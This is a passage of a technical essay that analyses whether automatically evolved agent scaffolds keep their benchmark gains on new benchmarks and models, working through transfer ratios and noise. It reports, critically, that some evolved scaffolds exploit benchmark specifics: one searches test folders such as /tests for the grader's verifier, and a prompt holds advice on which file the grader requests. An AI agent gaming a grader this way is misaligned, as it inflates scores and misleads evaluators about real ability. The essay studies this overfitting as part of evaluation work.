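At a baseline of 73.2%, (1 − p) ÷ p is 0.37, so a scaffold that fixes half of the failures lowers the score if it breaks more than about 18% of the successes.

Xia and colleagues compared TransHarness with three other evolution methods, starting from the same model, base scaffold and recorded runs. One was Meta-Harness. Another, Self-Harness, looks for recurring weaknesses and checks each edit for regressions on the development tasks. The third, RRSI, favours small edits backed by evidence. The rates below follow from the published percentages:

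| Method | Score on DeepSWE | Repaired (points) | Broken (points) | r | q | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 | 47.3% | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 | 49.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5 | 11.2 | 42.9% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 | 48.4% | 13.3% | 17.7% |

Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the development tasks but lost 4.1 points on the different benchmark. There it repaired nearly the same number of failures as TransHarness, but did worse because it broke 57 successful runs, compared with 33 for TransHarness.

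Some of these repairs and breakages happen by chance. If a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's coding study, about 6.5 points of repairs and 6.5 points of breakages would appear even if the scaffold stayed the same. Both r and q therefore overstate the scaffold's effect, although chance repairs and breakages cancel on average in the net change. Comparing two sets of runs with the base scaffold would measure these chance effects.

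The net changes are uncertain too. TransHarness's gain of 3.2 points has a 95% interval from −2.4 to +8.8, and the gains in the three runs were 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 points. Meta-Harness's loss has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the 339 pairs are treated as independent, so it could also be due to chance. Xia and colleagues also gave Meta-Harness a small search budget, trying only one candidate scaffold instead of the usual 60 or so.

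The evidence for TransHarness is stronger when its results are taken together. Xia and colleagues tested it with three models on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each model with a lightweight base scaffold and with a mature one. TransHarness raised scores in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by 3.5 on average.

DeepSWE shares no repositories with the development tasks. Tasks about features of ordinary software products make up 59% of the development set but only 3% of DeepSWE, where two-thirds of the tasks concern programming tools. Both sets still require an agent to change an existing codebase and pass hidden tests. Terminal-Bench differs more from the development set because many of its tasks involve building something new, processing data or configuring a system.

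### Why strong agents are harder to improve

As the baseline rises, a scaffold has fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. Solving the condition above for p shows where the balance tips:

p < r ÷ (r + q)

With the rates from DeepSWE, the threshold is 78% for TransHarness and 67% for Meta-Harness. If those rates stayed the same at every baseline, the changes in score would be:

| Baseline | TransHarness (points) | Meta-Harness (points) |
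|---|---|---|
| 30% | +29.9 | +26.2 |
| 50% | +17.5 | +12.1 |
| 73.2% | +3.2 | −4.1 |
| 90% | −7.1 | −16.0 |

The same edits could thus greatly raise a weak agent's score and lower a strong one's. In practice, r and q would differ between the two agents. A strong agent's remaining failures are harder to repair, which lowers r, but the edits may also be less likely to make it fail tasks it would otherwise solve, which lowers q. With DeepSeek's own scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, TransHarness raised the score from 89.9% to 95.5%. At that baseline, edits raise the score only if q is below about a ninth of r. The interval for this gain also includes zero (−1.1 to +12.4 points).

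Early successes in automatic scaffold design mostly started from much lower scores. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune had a model write new agents as code, test them and build on an archive of earlier designs. Agents found on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, beat hand-designed agents by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 points on GSM-Hard. The result was encouraging, but the benchmarks are closely related, since MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems.

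The Darwin Gödel Machine, which followed in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. It began with little more than tools for running commands and editing files, and it raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. Its gains also carried over to tasks outside the search. At a baseline of 20%, failures outnumber successes four to one, so an edit can raise the score even if it breaks successes at almost four times the rate at which it repairs failures.

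The size of a gain on a new benchmark still depends heavily on the starting point. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, evolved a browser scaffold for Monet, a Salesforce agent, on 300 synthetic requests and tested it on 1,260 real tasks from WebArena-Infinity, which have a different grader but involve the same ten applications. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. But Monet was originally a coding agent, and GPT-5.5 in an existing browser scaffold already scored 86.1%. Measured against that scaffold, the gain is 6.9 points instead of 49.5.

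### Moving scaffolds in both directions

A scaffold that does well on a second benchmark may only have moved to one where almost any extra checking helps. Developing one scaffold on each benchmark and swapping them makes this easier to spot. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, did this with two tests of secure programming. SecRepoBench asks for code in real repositories, and BaxBench asks for web applications. In both, a solution counts only if it passes the functional tests and also withstands a known attack. The model was Gemini 3.6 Flash:

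| Developed on | Tested on | Base scaffold | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | BaxBench | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| BaxBench | SecRepoBench | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

When transferred between SecRepoBench and BaxBench in either direction, Meta-Harness scored below the base scaffold, while Yu and colleagues' own method, Harmony Harness, scored above it. On the tasks used for development, Harmony Harness had gained 30.0 points on SecRepoBench and 25.0 on BaxBench. Its transfer ratios are therefore 0.47 from SecRepoBench to BaxBench (14.2/30.0) and 0.93 in the other direction (23.3/25.0).

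The table covers only 28 BaxBench tasks and 30 SecRepoBench tasks. Meta-Harness's drop is one task on BaxBench and three on SecRepoBench, and Harmony Harness's gains are four and seven tasks. All six scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which is surprising because Yu and colleagues describe them as averages over three runs.

Extra computation may account for some of the improvement. On BaxBench, the version of Harmony Harness evolved on that benchmark used about 63,000 tokens per task, compared with 32,000 for the base scaffold. Yu and colleagues did not test the base scaffold with twice its usual token budget.

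A larger test used CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages. The scaffold evolved on BaxBench produced code that was both correct and secure on 87.4% of them, against 73.1% for Claude Code. The gain appeared in every language, including C and C++, which BaxBench doesn't cover. But Claude Code wasn't the scaffold that evolution started from, and it had only one attempt, without the evolved scaffold's checks. All three benchmarks also reward looking for security holes, so these results are weak evidence of whether the gains transfer to other kinds of work.

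Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, using a single score that combined functionality and security. It raised the share of secure solutions by 20.0 points on the SecRepoBench tasks used for development, but produced no gain on 30 tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Harmony Harness raised the share by 36.6 points on the development tasks and by 20.0 points on the unfamiliar crash types.

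Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, tested a wider gap between types of work. They collected new tasks from public sources, half of them resembling Terminal-Bench and half resembling SWE-bench, and evolved a separate scaffold on 120 of each. No task came from the benchmarks themselves. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, the results were:

| Evolved on | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Transfer ratio |
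|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 4.9 points | 2.4 points | 0.49 |
| Software repair tasks | 1.9 points | 3.0 points | 0.62 |

These ratios are more informative than most because both gains were measured on unseen tasks, so memorised tasks can't inflate the denominator. About half of each gain remained when the type of work changed. The smallest gain, 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench, is only 5 more successes in 267 runs.

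Wu and colleagues also used Meta-Harness to evolve a scaffold on the same terminal tasks, and it gained 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Meta-Harness may have gained here but lost on DeepSWE because the baseline here, 47.6%, left more failures to repair and the search was much longer. Neither result is precise enough to show whether Meta-Harness usually helps or hurts on new benchmarks.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested transfer in one direction only, running a scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 unchanged on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 84.2% of the tasks, 3.4 points more than what they call a "fix-skill reference". They don't report a score for Monet's unevolved scaffold on these tasks, so the 3.4 points are not a gain in the sense used here. They conclude that evolution produced general competence, but acknowledge that this improvement is far smaller than those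 on the benchmarks used for development.

*Bad Genius* (2026) reports a test outside programming, using two question-answering benchmarks. A scaffold evolved on OfficeQA with GPT-5.6 Sol and then run on FinanceBench with GPT-5.4 showed no detectable difference in score from the base scaffold. The interval for the difference was −3.3 to +3.1 points, over 150 questions with five runs each. Because the model changed along with the benchmark, it is unclear which change removed the benefit.

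### What the edits contained

When scores are too noisy to explain a result, reading the edits to the scaffold can help. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) published the edits from their experiment in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* They gave three methods 200 runs each to improve a GPT-5.5-based agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 hard tasks with longer time limits, tested the frozen scaffolds, and gave each method another 200 runs on all 22 tasks. This is a milder test than the ones above because the new tasks come from the same benchmark.

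The published transfer score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 used for development. Subtracting the results for the first 12 leaves the score on the new ones:

| Method | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base scaffold | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% (unchanged) |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

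GEPA, which edits only the prompt, gained 8.3 points on the first tasks and lost 15 on the new ones. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three named tasks. One lesson covered how to set up a web server, including which file the grader would request. Such advice can't help with protein design or code-breaking, which were among the new tasks, and it takes up space in every prompt.

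Meta-Harness had made the scaffold better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls. Both problems can occur on almost any task. But in the second round, every candidate it produced did worse than the existing scaffold, and the scaffold it ended up with scored 59.1%.

RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Its first round added a check that looks for the task's verifier and tests the result before the agent finishes. The second round extended the search to particular folders, including `/tests`. This change isn't specific to any one task, but it relies on where a benchmark stores its tests, so it could help on many Terminal-Bench tasks and do nothing for a user whose project has no such folder.

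Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and credit RELAI-VCL with "the only positive transfer to unseen tasks". On the 10 new tasks alone, Meta-Harness also improved on the base scaffold, with 14 successes out of 20 to RELAI-VCL's 13. Meta-Harness's transfer ratio would be almost 5, which mainly shows how unreliable the ratio is with samples this small. The evidence for RELAI-VCL is stronger in the second round, where it kept its earlier gains and added to them, but that comparison also includes tasks used for development.

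### Designing edits that transfer

The methods with the best transfer results restrict what an edit may contain or when it may act. Harmony Harness stores general parts separately from parts specific to one benchmark. For example, running code in a container is general, but the choice of container image may be specific to a benchmark. If a general part relies on a fact about one benchmark, the method moves that fact to the benchmark's folder or rewrites the part to look the fact up during the run. When the scaffold moves to a new benchmark, only the general parts load.

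Yu and colleagues credit this separation for the transfer between SecRepoBench and BaxBench. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't run the scaffold on the second benchmark with the first benchmark's parts left in. Harmony Harness also plans a separate workflow for each task, which improved results on held-out tasks. An experiment on the operation that sorts parts into the two groups used only six tasks, and each reported gain was a single task.

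TransHarness limits when advice appears. A model compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and identifies the decision that separated them. It then writes a piece of advice and a trigger that detects similar situations. One trigger fires after the agent passes a check it wrote itself, and the advice is to look for requirements the check didn't cover. On one DeepSWE task, this led the agent to test a neglected case and repair its code, which then passed all 43 task-specific tests, compared with 41 for the base scaffold.

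Before accepting a trigger, the method replays it on recorded runs of other tasks. It rejects triggers that fire almost everywhere or that fire more often on successful runs than on failed ones. A separate review then checks whether the advice depends on the original task's solution. In an early draft, one rule was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer narrowed it to failures caused by the agent's change, because the original wording would have led agents to repair unrelated code.

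Xia and colleagues measured what these choices contribute on DeepSWE:

| Version | Score | Repaired (points) | Broken (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| Same advice at the first opportunity | 72.6% | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Fixed correction instead of a prompt to re-examine | 65.5% | 8.8 | 16.5 |

Giving the advice too early repaired about as many failed runs but broke more successful ones. Giving the agent a ready-made correction instead of prompting it to re-examine the evidence did more damage. In a test of this size, the first difference (3.8 points) could be due to chance, but the second (10.9 points) is much less likely to be.

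The amount of development data may also matter. Versions of TransHarness built from 25 and 50 tasks lost 3.2 and 2.4 points on DeepSWE, whereas those built from 75 and 100 tasks gained 1.2 and 3.2. The 50-task version fixed more failures than the 100-task version but also caused far more new ones. The versions built from fewer tasks also used somewhat different selection settings, so the number of tasks isn't the only possible cause.

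A simpler safeguard is to forbid task-specific edits. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bars the model that edits the scaffold from mentioning task names, test names or private functions from the code under test, and from writing code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Every rule must state when it applies, and the model has to answer the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

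With this restriction, evolution on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised GPT-5.4's score on the other 450 from 51.6% to 58.4%. AHE, which has no such restriction, reached 54.7%. The restriction may not explain this difference, because the two methods differ in other ways and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues didn't run their own loop with only the restriction removed. When they kept the restriction and added feedback from the agent about its scaffold, the score on the 50 development tasks rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. Banning names and keywords therefore doesn't stop every form of overfitting. All these tasks come from one benchmark, so the results are evidence about held-out tasks and only indirectly about other benchmarks.

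Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also forbid code whose only effect is to give advice at certain moments, which is what TransHarness's triggers do. They argue that such code has to rely on broad signals, such as recent commands, to determine when to give advice, so it will fire on unrelated tasks. TransHarness's replay test addresses that objection, and its results suggest that triggers can work if someone checks where they fire. Without such a check, putting the advice in the general prompt is probably safer.

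Limiting each edit to one part of the scaffold may also help. ModularRSI evolves five parts separately, including the control loop and context handling, and then combines them. It prioritizes changes supported by evidence from several tasks. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this method raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 52.4%. With the same search budget, evolving all five parts together lowered it to 44.2%, and evolving the scaffold without dividing it into parts lowered it to 46.4%. Each method's score comes from a single evolved scaffold, so another search could have ended differently. Evolving the parts separately also makes it easier to trace a failure to the edit that caused it.

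Checking for regressions during development is useful, but an edit to a scaffold can pass every check and still break tasks unlike the ones checked. Self-Harness checked for regressions only on SWE-bench Pro tasks, and on DeepSWE it repaired 45 failures but broke 44 successful runs.

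## Moving the scaffold to another current model

A scaffold can be free of facts about any benchmark and still be full of fixes for one model's habits. To check for this, an evaluator freezes a scaffold developed with model A and runs model B in it on the same tasks. Three scores for model B are useful:

- S(B, H₀), its score in the base scaffold
- S(B, H_A), its score in the scaffold developed with model A
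- S(B, H_B), its score in a scaffold developed for model B by the same method

The first two, together with A's gain, give the transfer ratio. The third score costs much more to obtain, and most studies leave it out, but a team deciding whether to borrow a scaffold or build one needs it:

share kept by borrowing = [S(B, H_A) − S(B, H₀)] ÷ [S(B, H_B) − S(B, H₀)]

In a hypothetical example, a scaffold that adds 2 points for model A and 6 for model B has a transfer ratio of 3. If a scaffold built for B would have added 20 points, the one borrowed from A still provides only 30% of that gain.

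### Gains that reached other models

Meta-Harness's retrieval rules for mathematics raised the average score of five models, and several later methods have also helped models they weren't developed with. The widest test comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*. Their scaffold keeps a bank of past runs with a diagnosis of each. For every new task it looks up similar successes and failures and adjusts itself accordingly. Developed with GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, it raised that model's score from 72.2% to 80.6%. Six other models then used it without any further search:

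| Model | Base | MemoHarness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |

The average gain is 10.0 points. (The paper's figure of 9.8 includes GPT-5.3-Codex.) But the test had only 18 tasks, so each task counts for 5.6 points, and five of the six gains amount to two tasks or fewer. The fact that all six models improved is better evidence than any single gain, because if the scaffold made no difference, this would happen by luck only about once in 64 tries.

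The transferred scaffold includes both procedures and a bank of GPT-5.3-Codex's own runs, so a weaker model has examples of how a stronger one handled similar tasks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the bank separately in every setting, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from those runs.

Harness Compass, which bars edits that mention particular tasks, produced a smaller gain on a larger sample. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues froze the scaffold they had evolved with GPT-5.4 and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in it. Sonnet's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. On the 450 tasks not used to evolve the scaffold, Sonnet's score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, while GPT-5.4's had risen from 51.6% to 60.4%. The transfer ratio on those tasks is therefore 0.39 (3.4/8.8).

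The gain shrank partly because Sonnet had far fewer failures to begin with. The scaffold removed 11% of them, compared with 18% of GPT-5.4's. The gain is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce between two single runs on 450 tasks, assuming that reruns change 13% of outcomes as they did in Liu and Han's study. Both models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the base scaffold provided only a shell.

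Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, moved a scaffold to a weaker model from the same developer. They evolved it with Claude Opus 4.6 on GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands on a simulated smartphone, and then ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in it. Both models faced the same 300 test tasks, three times each. The table also covers two rival methods and versions of AutoSaddler with one feature removed:

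| Scaffold evolved with Opus 4.6 | Gain with Opus 4.6 (points) | Gain with Haiku 4.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Without close reading of failed runs | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Without guidance on types of edit | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Without checks on other tasks | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| GEPA | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Meta-Harness | 0.2 | 0.2 |

AutoSaddler's transfer ratio is 0.62. GEPA and Meta-Harness did little for Haiku, but they had done almost nothing for Opus either, so this isn't a failure of transfer. The second row is more worrying because the scaffold helped Opus by nearly 5 points and did nothing for Haiku. It was built using a single model call that guessed at the cause of each failure instead of investigating the run and the code. A shallow diagnosis may produce advice that only a stronger model can interpret sensibly, though differences of this size could also be due to chance.

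Haiku gained less than Opus even though it had much more room to improve, with a base score of 30.0% against 53.0%. Limited room to improve can therefore explain the smaller gain in the Harness Compass test but not in this one.

### Gains that mostly stayed behind

Results from Scale AI's benchmark for automatic scaffold design are less encouraging. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five models improve simple starting scaffolds on four benchmarks. Each model worked in three different coding scaffolds and made three attempts per benchmark in each, producing 180 finished scaffolds. Each finished scaffold was developed around one model, and the researchers then ran it unchanged with two others.

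They report normalised gains, which divide the gain by the room left above the base score. A rise from 40% to 70% counts as 0.50, for example. Averaging their results over all 15 combinations of model and coding scaffold gives these figures, with transfer ratios in brackets:

| Benchmark | Model used in development | First unseen model | Second unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.47 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.04 (0.09) | Grok Build 0.1: 0.24 (0.50) |
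| BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.30 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.10 (0.33) | Grok Build 0.1: 0.01 (0.04) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Grok Build 0.1: 0.13 | GPT-5.4 mini: 0.02 (0.13) | GPT-OSS-120B: 0.03 (0.25) |

All six ratios are one half or lower, and which of the two unseen models kept more of the gain depended on the benchmark. Grok Build kept half of the gain on OfficeQA, which asks questions about business documents, and almost none on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research in a fixed collection of texts. GPT-5.4 mini showed the opposite pattern.

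How much of the gain transferred also depended on which model wrote the scaffold. On OfficeQA, scaffolds written by Claude Opus 5 kept 72% of their gain when moved to Grok Build, while those written by GPT-5.6 Sol kept 21%.

Gains on the fourth benchmark, GAIA, can't be read in the same way because its starting scaffold is a stub that scores zero with every model, so any working agent shows a large gain. Across all four benchmarks, 24 of 356 tests with an unseen model scored zero because the model's server rejected the scaffold's requests, for instance over a parameter it didn't accept, and 23 of those were on GAIA. All nine scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for GAIA failed this way with Grok Build, yet scored around 49% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A user would notice such a fault at once and could probably fix it in minutes, so an evaluator should fix it and rerun the test before concluding that a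 scaffold doesn't transfer.

Weak starting points probably explain some of the lost gain. On OfficeQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the starting scaffold scored 34.1% and the evolved scaffolds averaged about 65%, while an unmodified mini-swe-agent scored 73.4%. On all four benchmarks, the best of five existing scaffolds beat the average evolved one with the same model used in development. Much of the original gain must have come from fixing faults in a poor starting agent, and those fixes help less with a model that the faults didn't affect.

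### Borrowed scaffolds against fitted ones

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) compares a borrowed scaffold with one made for the new model, which none of the studies above does. Its method evolves scaffolds for repairing security flaws. In each round, one model attempts a batch of repairs, and a second model, the builder, reads the runs and proposes edits to the scaffold. The method keeps an edit only if it improves results on separate tasks and does so again in fresh runs.

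The main test is SEC-bench, with 200 real vulnerabilities. The grader rebuilds the program with the agent's patch and checks whether the input that used to trigger the flaw still does. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, already solved 87.5% of the tasks in the base scaffold, and building a scaffold for it added nothing. Two other models then borrowed that scaffold. The table compares the result with scaffolds built for each of them, by two different builders:

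| Model | Built for it by Claude Opus 5.5 | Built for it by Muse-Glimmer | Borrowed from Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +32.2 points | +26.7 points | +24.5 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +32.2 points | +3.8 points | −12.2 points |

One scaffold produced no gain on the model it was built for, but it raised Gemma's score by 24.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS's by 12.2. The transfer ratio can't be calculated because the original gain was zero.

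Lbath and colleagues conclude that each model gains most from a scaffold built for it, because Gemma gained 24.5 points with Muse-Glimmer's scaffold and 32.2 with its own. On those figures, the borrowed scaffold gives 76% of the gain. But Opus 5.5 built Gemma's scaffold, while Muse-Glimmer built its own in the only build they report for it. When the same model builds both scaffolds, Gemma gains 24.5 points with the borrowed one and 26.7 with its own, so the borrowed scaffold gives 92% of the gain. Most of the apparent advantage of Gemma's own scaffold may therefore come from Opus 5.5 being a better builder.

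The fit between scaffold and model matters more for GPT-OSS. It scored 16 points higher in a scaffold built for it than in one built for another model, even though Muse-Glimmer built both. That gap is far too large to blame on chance. Smaller changes in this study are less reliable, since Gemma's base score differed by 4 points between two sets of runs. Nemotron-3.5 lost 3.0 points in the scaffold built for Gemma-4-31B, and its score did not change in one built for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Both results are consistent with no effect.

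### Procedures, habits and tool formats

Lbath and colleagues attribute Gemma's gain from the borrowed scaffold to general repair procedures that a weaker model lacks. This would also explain why Muse-Glimmer gained nothing, if it already follows such procedures unprompted. In one of their tasks, for example, Gemma-4-E4B had to stop a media program from crashing on a null pointer. It made an incomplete fix and reran the test four times without rebuilding the program, so each result came from the old version. Its own scaffold later supplied a tool, `fixcheck`, that rebuilds the program and reruns the test in one step. With that tool, the test immediately showed that the crash remained, and the model found the second faulty branch and finished in 11 steps. The tool could help any model that skips the rebuild, but would add little beyond convenience for one that always rebuilds.

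Other edits correct a model's habits. In the base scaffold, Gemma-4-31B got stuck in 37% of its runs, repeating commands it had already tried. On one task it printed the same few passages of code 133 times in a row until it ran out of steps. Gemma-4-E4B tended instead to stop too early, after a median of 16 steps, usually with a wrong patch or none.

The builder changed the scaffold to suit each model. For the larger one, it added a guard that interrupts after three repeated commands and a way to restart with a note about what had been learned. It also found that runs with several early comments in the model's commands succeeded 70% of the time and never looped, while the others succeeded 43% of the time and looped in 28% of cases. Requiring a comment before every command raised the score on the separate test tasks by 32.5 points. For the smaller model, the builder blocked it from finishing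 until `fixcheck` reported success.

Swapping these treatments between models would make little sense, and some direct evidence supports this. When Lbath and colleagues removed the loop guard from Gemma-4-E4B's scaffold, its score didn't measurably change, so the guard was useless there but harmless. Other treatments could do harm. Compulsory comments might slow down a model that already reasons well before acting and make it use more tokens, and an instruction never to finish could keep a persistent model working on a task it can't solve.

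It is hard to borrow only the useful parts of a scaffold. Removing only Gemma-4-E4B's new instructions erased 35.5 of the 36.1 points it had gained, and removing only its three new tools erased 30.4. These losses add up to far more than the total gain because the parts depend on one another, since a rule about when `fixcheck` must pass, for example, is useless without the `fixcheck` tool.

Tool formats are a third source of misfit. GPT-OSS-120B kept corrupting source files when it edited several lines through ordinary shell commands. The builder gave it `apply_patch`, an editing tool that OpenAI's Codex also uses, and the model, also from OpenAI, handled that format well. The builder of the borrowed scaffold was working with a different company's model and had no reason to include that tool. In one of Ursekar and colleagues' OfficeQA runs, an edit recovers tool calls that the model has written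 into its ordinary text in DSML, the markup that DeepSeek's models use for such calls. That repair can help DeepSeek-V4-Flash a lot and GPT-5.4 mini not at all. Qwen3.8-27B had the same kind of problem when it called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, as described earlier.

Edits to code may transfer better than edits to instructions, because code runs the same way whichever model is in use. Park and colleagues found some support for this in their runs with Opus 4.6. Edits to tools and control logic repaired 55% of the failures they were tested on and broke 8% of the successes, while edits to wording repaired 58% but broke 17%. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with Haiku, though, and the DSML repair is code that suits only one developer's models.

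### Training inside a scaffold

Tool formats matter because models learn them in training. Developers now train models as agents by rewarding successful runs inside one or more scaffolds, and a model can become adapted to the prompts and tools used in those scaffolds. That may be why, in Bjarnason and colleagues' reruns, R2E-Gym worked much better with DeepSWE-preview, which had been trained in it, than with Devstral-2, though the two models also differ in other ways.

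DeepSeek tries to avoid such dependence by training in many scaffolds. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes reinforcement learning across several versions of Claude Code and across a mixture that includes OpenCode, pi and DeepSeek's own scaffold. The developers also merged models from separate training runs to combine what each had learned. They then tested the finished model in eight configurations, with everything but the scaffold held constant:

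| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds. The model does work in all of them, and it never collapses the way Qwen3.8-27B did in Goose. But the 8.7-point spread on DeepSWE, with eight attempts per task, is still substantial. The model's headline score of 74.2% puts it level with Claude Opus 5, at 74.0%, while its 65.5% in OpenCode would put it below Kimi K3, at 67.5%.

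The model also scored at most 2 points higher in OpenCode and pi, which were both part of the training mixture, than in Codex, which the report doesn't list there. It did best on DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, which is also not listed but resembles the Minimal mode in which DeepSeek did much of the training. Simple scaffolds may just suit the model or the tasks. The report includes no comparison model trained for equally long in one scaffold and tested in all eight, which DeepSeek would need to show that varied training produced the robustness.

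Using a developer's own scaffold does not reliably improve a model's performance either. Ursekar and colleagues compared how well models designed scaffolds when run in their native scaffolds and in shared ones. The native scaffold won 10 of 20 comparisons against OpenCode and 6 of 20 against mini-swe-agent, consistent with the earlier finding that native scaffolds have no advantage on average. Training can make a model good at using certain tools without making the scaffold around those tools the best one for a given job.

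### When to reuse and when to rebuild

A team with a new model and an old scaffold should first check that the server accepts the requests, that the scaffold can read the model's tool calls, and that edits arrive intact. It should then run the model several times in each of three scaffolds on a sample of the team's own tasks: the base scaffold, the old scaffold, and a simple general-purpose scaffold such as mini-swe-agent. The third is included because existing scaffolds often beat evolved ones in Ursekar and colleagues' tests.

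Reusing the old scaffold makes sense if it clearly beats both alternatives and causes few failures on tasks the model could already solve. Before settling on it, the team should read some failed runs and try removing guards against habits the new model doesn't have. If the old scaffold does worse than the base, as it did for GPT-OSS, the team should drop it, even if it worked well with the previous model.

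Whether to build a new one is then largely a matter of volume. Let d be the extra success rate expected from a fitted scaffold, N the number of future tasks, v the value of each additional success and C the full cost of the build. Rebuilding pays if:

N × d × v > C

Suppose building a fitted scaffold costs $500 and each extra success is worth $5. With Opus 5.5 as builder, the fitted scaffold for Gemma added 7.7 points over the borrowed one. At that gap, the build would pay for itself after about 1,300 tasks. With Muse-Glimmer as builder, the gap was 2.2 points, so it would take about 4,500 tasks.

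The $500 and $5 figures are invented, but building a scaffold has become cheap. Lbath and colleagues paid about $22 for the builder's 85 minutes of work on Gemma-4-31B's scaffold. The $22 excludes the cost of running Gemma on the training and test tasks. It also excludes the cost of assembling nearly 200 vulnerabilities with reliable automatic grading, which would be the larger expense for most teams.

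The model that builds the scaffold also has to be good enough to understand the failures. Gemma-4-31B gained 6.5 points with a scaffold it built itself, compared with 26.7 points with one built by Muse-Glimmer. A team that lacks graded tasks or a stronger model to build the scaffold is probably better off with a simple general-purpose scaffold than with one tuned to a different model.

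## Checking whether the gain survives stronger models

Teams replace their models every few months and often keep the scaffold. A gain that holds across today's models can still disappear with the next generation. To find out, an evaluator repeats one comparison, with and without the technique, on successive models, and keeps the tasks, the limits and both scaffolds fixed:

gain with model i = S(Mᵢ, H₁) − S(Mᵢ, H₀)

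Successive releases from one developer make the cleanest series, since fewer other things change between them.

A shrinking gain can mislead, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. The normalised gain, which Ursekar and colleagues used, allows for this. It is the share of the base scaffold's failures that the technique removes:

share of failures removed = gain ÷ (100% − base score)

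A technique that fixes a quarter of the failures and breaks nothing adds 20 points for a model that scores 20% and 5 points for one that scores 80%, but the share is 25% for both. If the share falls along with the gain, the shrinking room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. (Faulty tasks that no agent can solve lower the real ceiling, so on a nearly solved benchmark the share can fall for that reason too.)

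### Four prompting techniques from 2022 and 2023

Prompting techniques have the longest record. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022, using prompts that contained a few solved examples with their working. They raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users had to write a new prompt for each kind of task until a later version replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which often helped less.

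Self-consistency samples many chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. It works when correct chains reach the same answer and wrong ones reach different answers. With 40 chains per question, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

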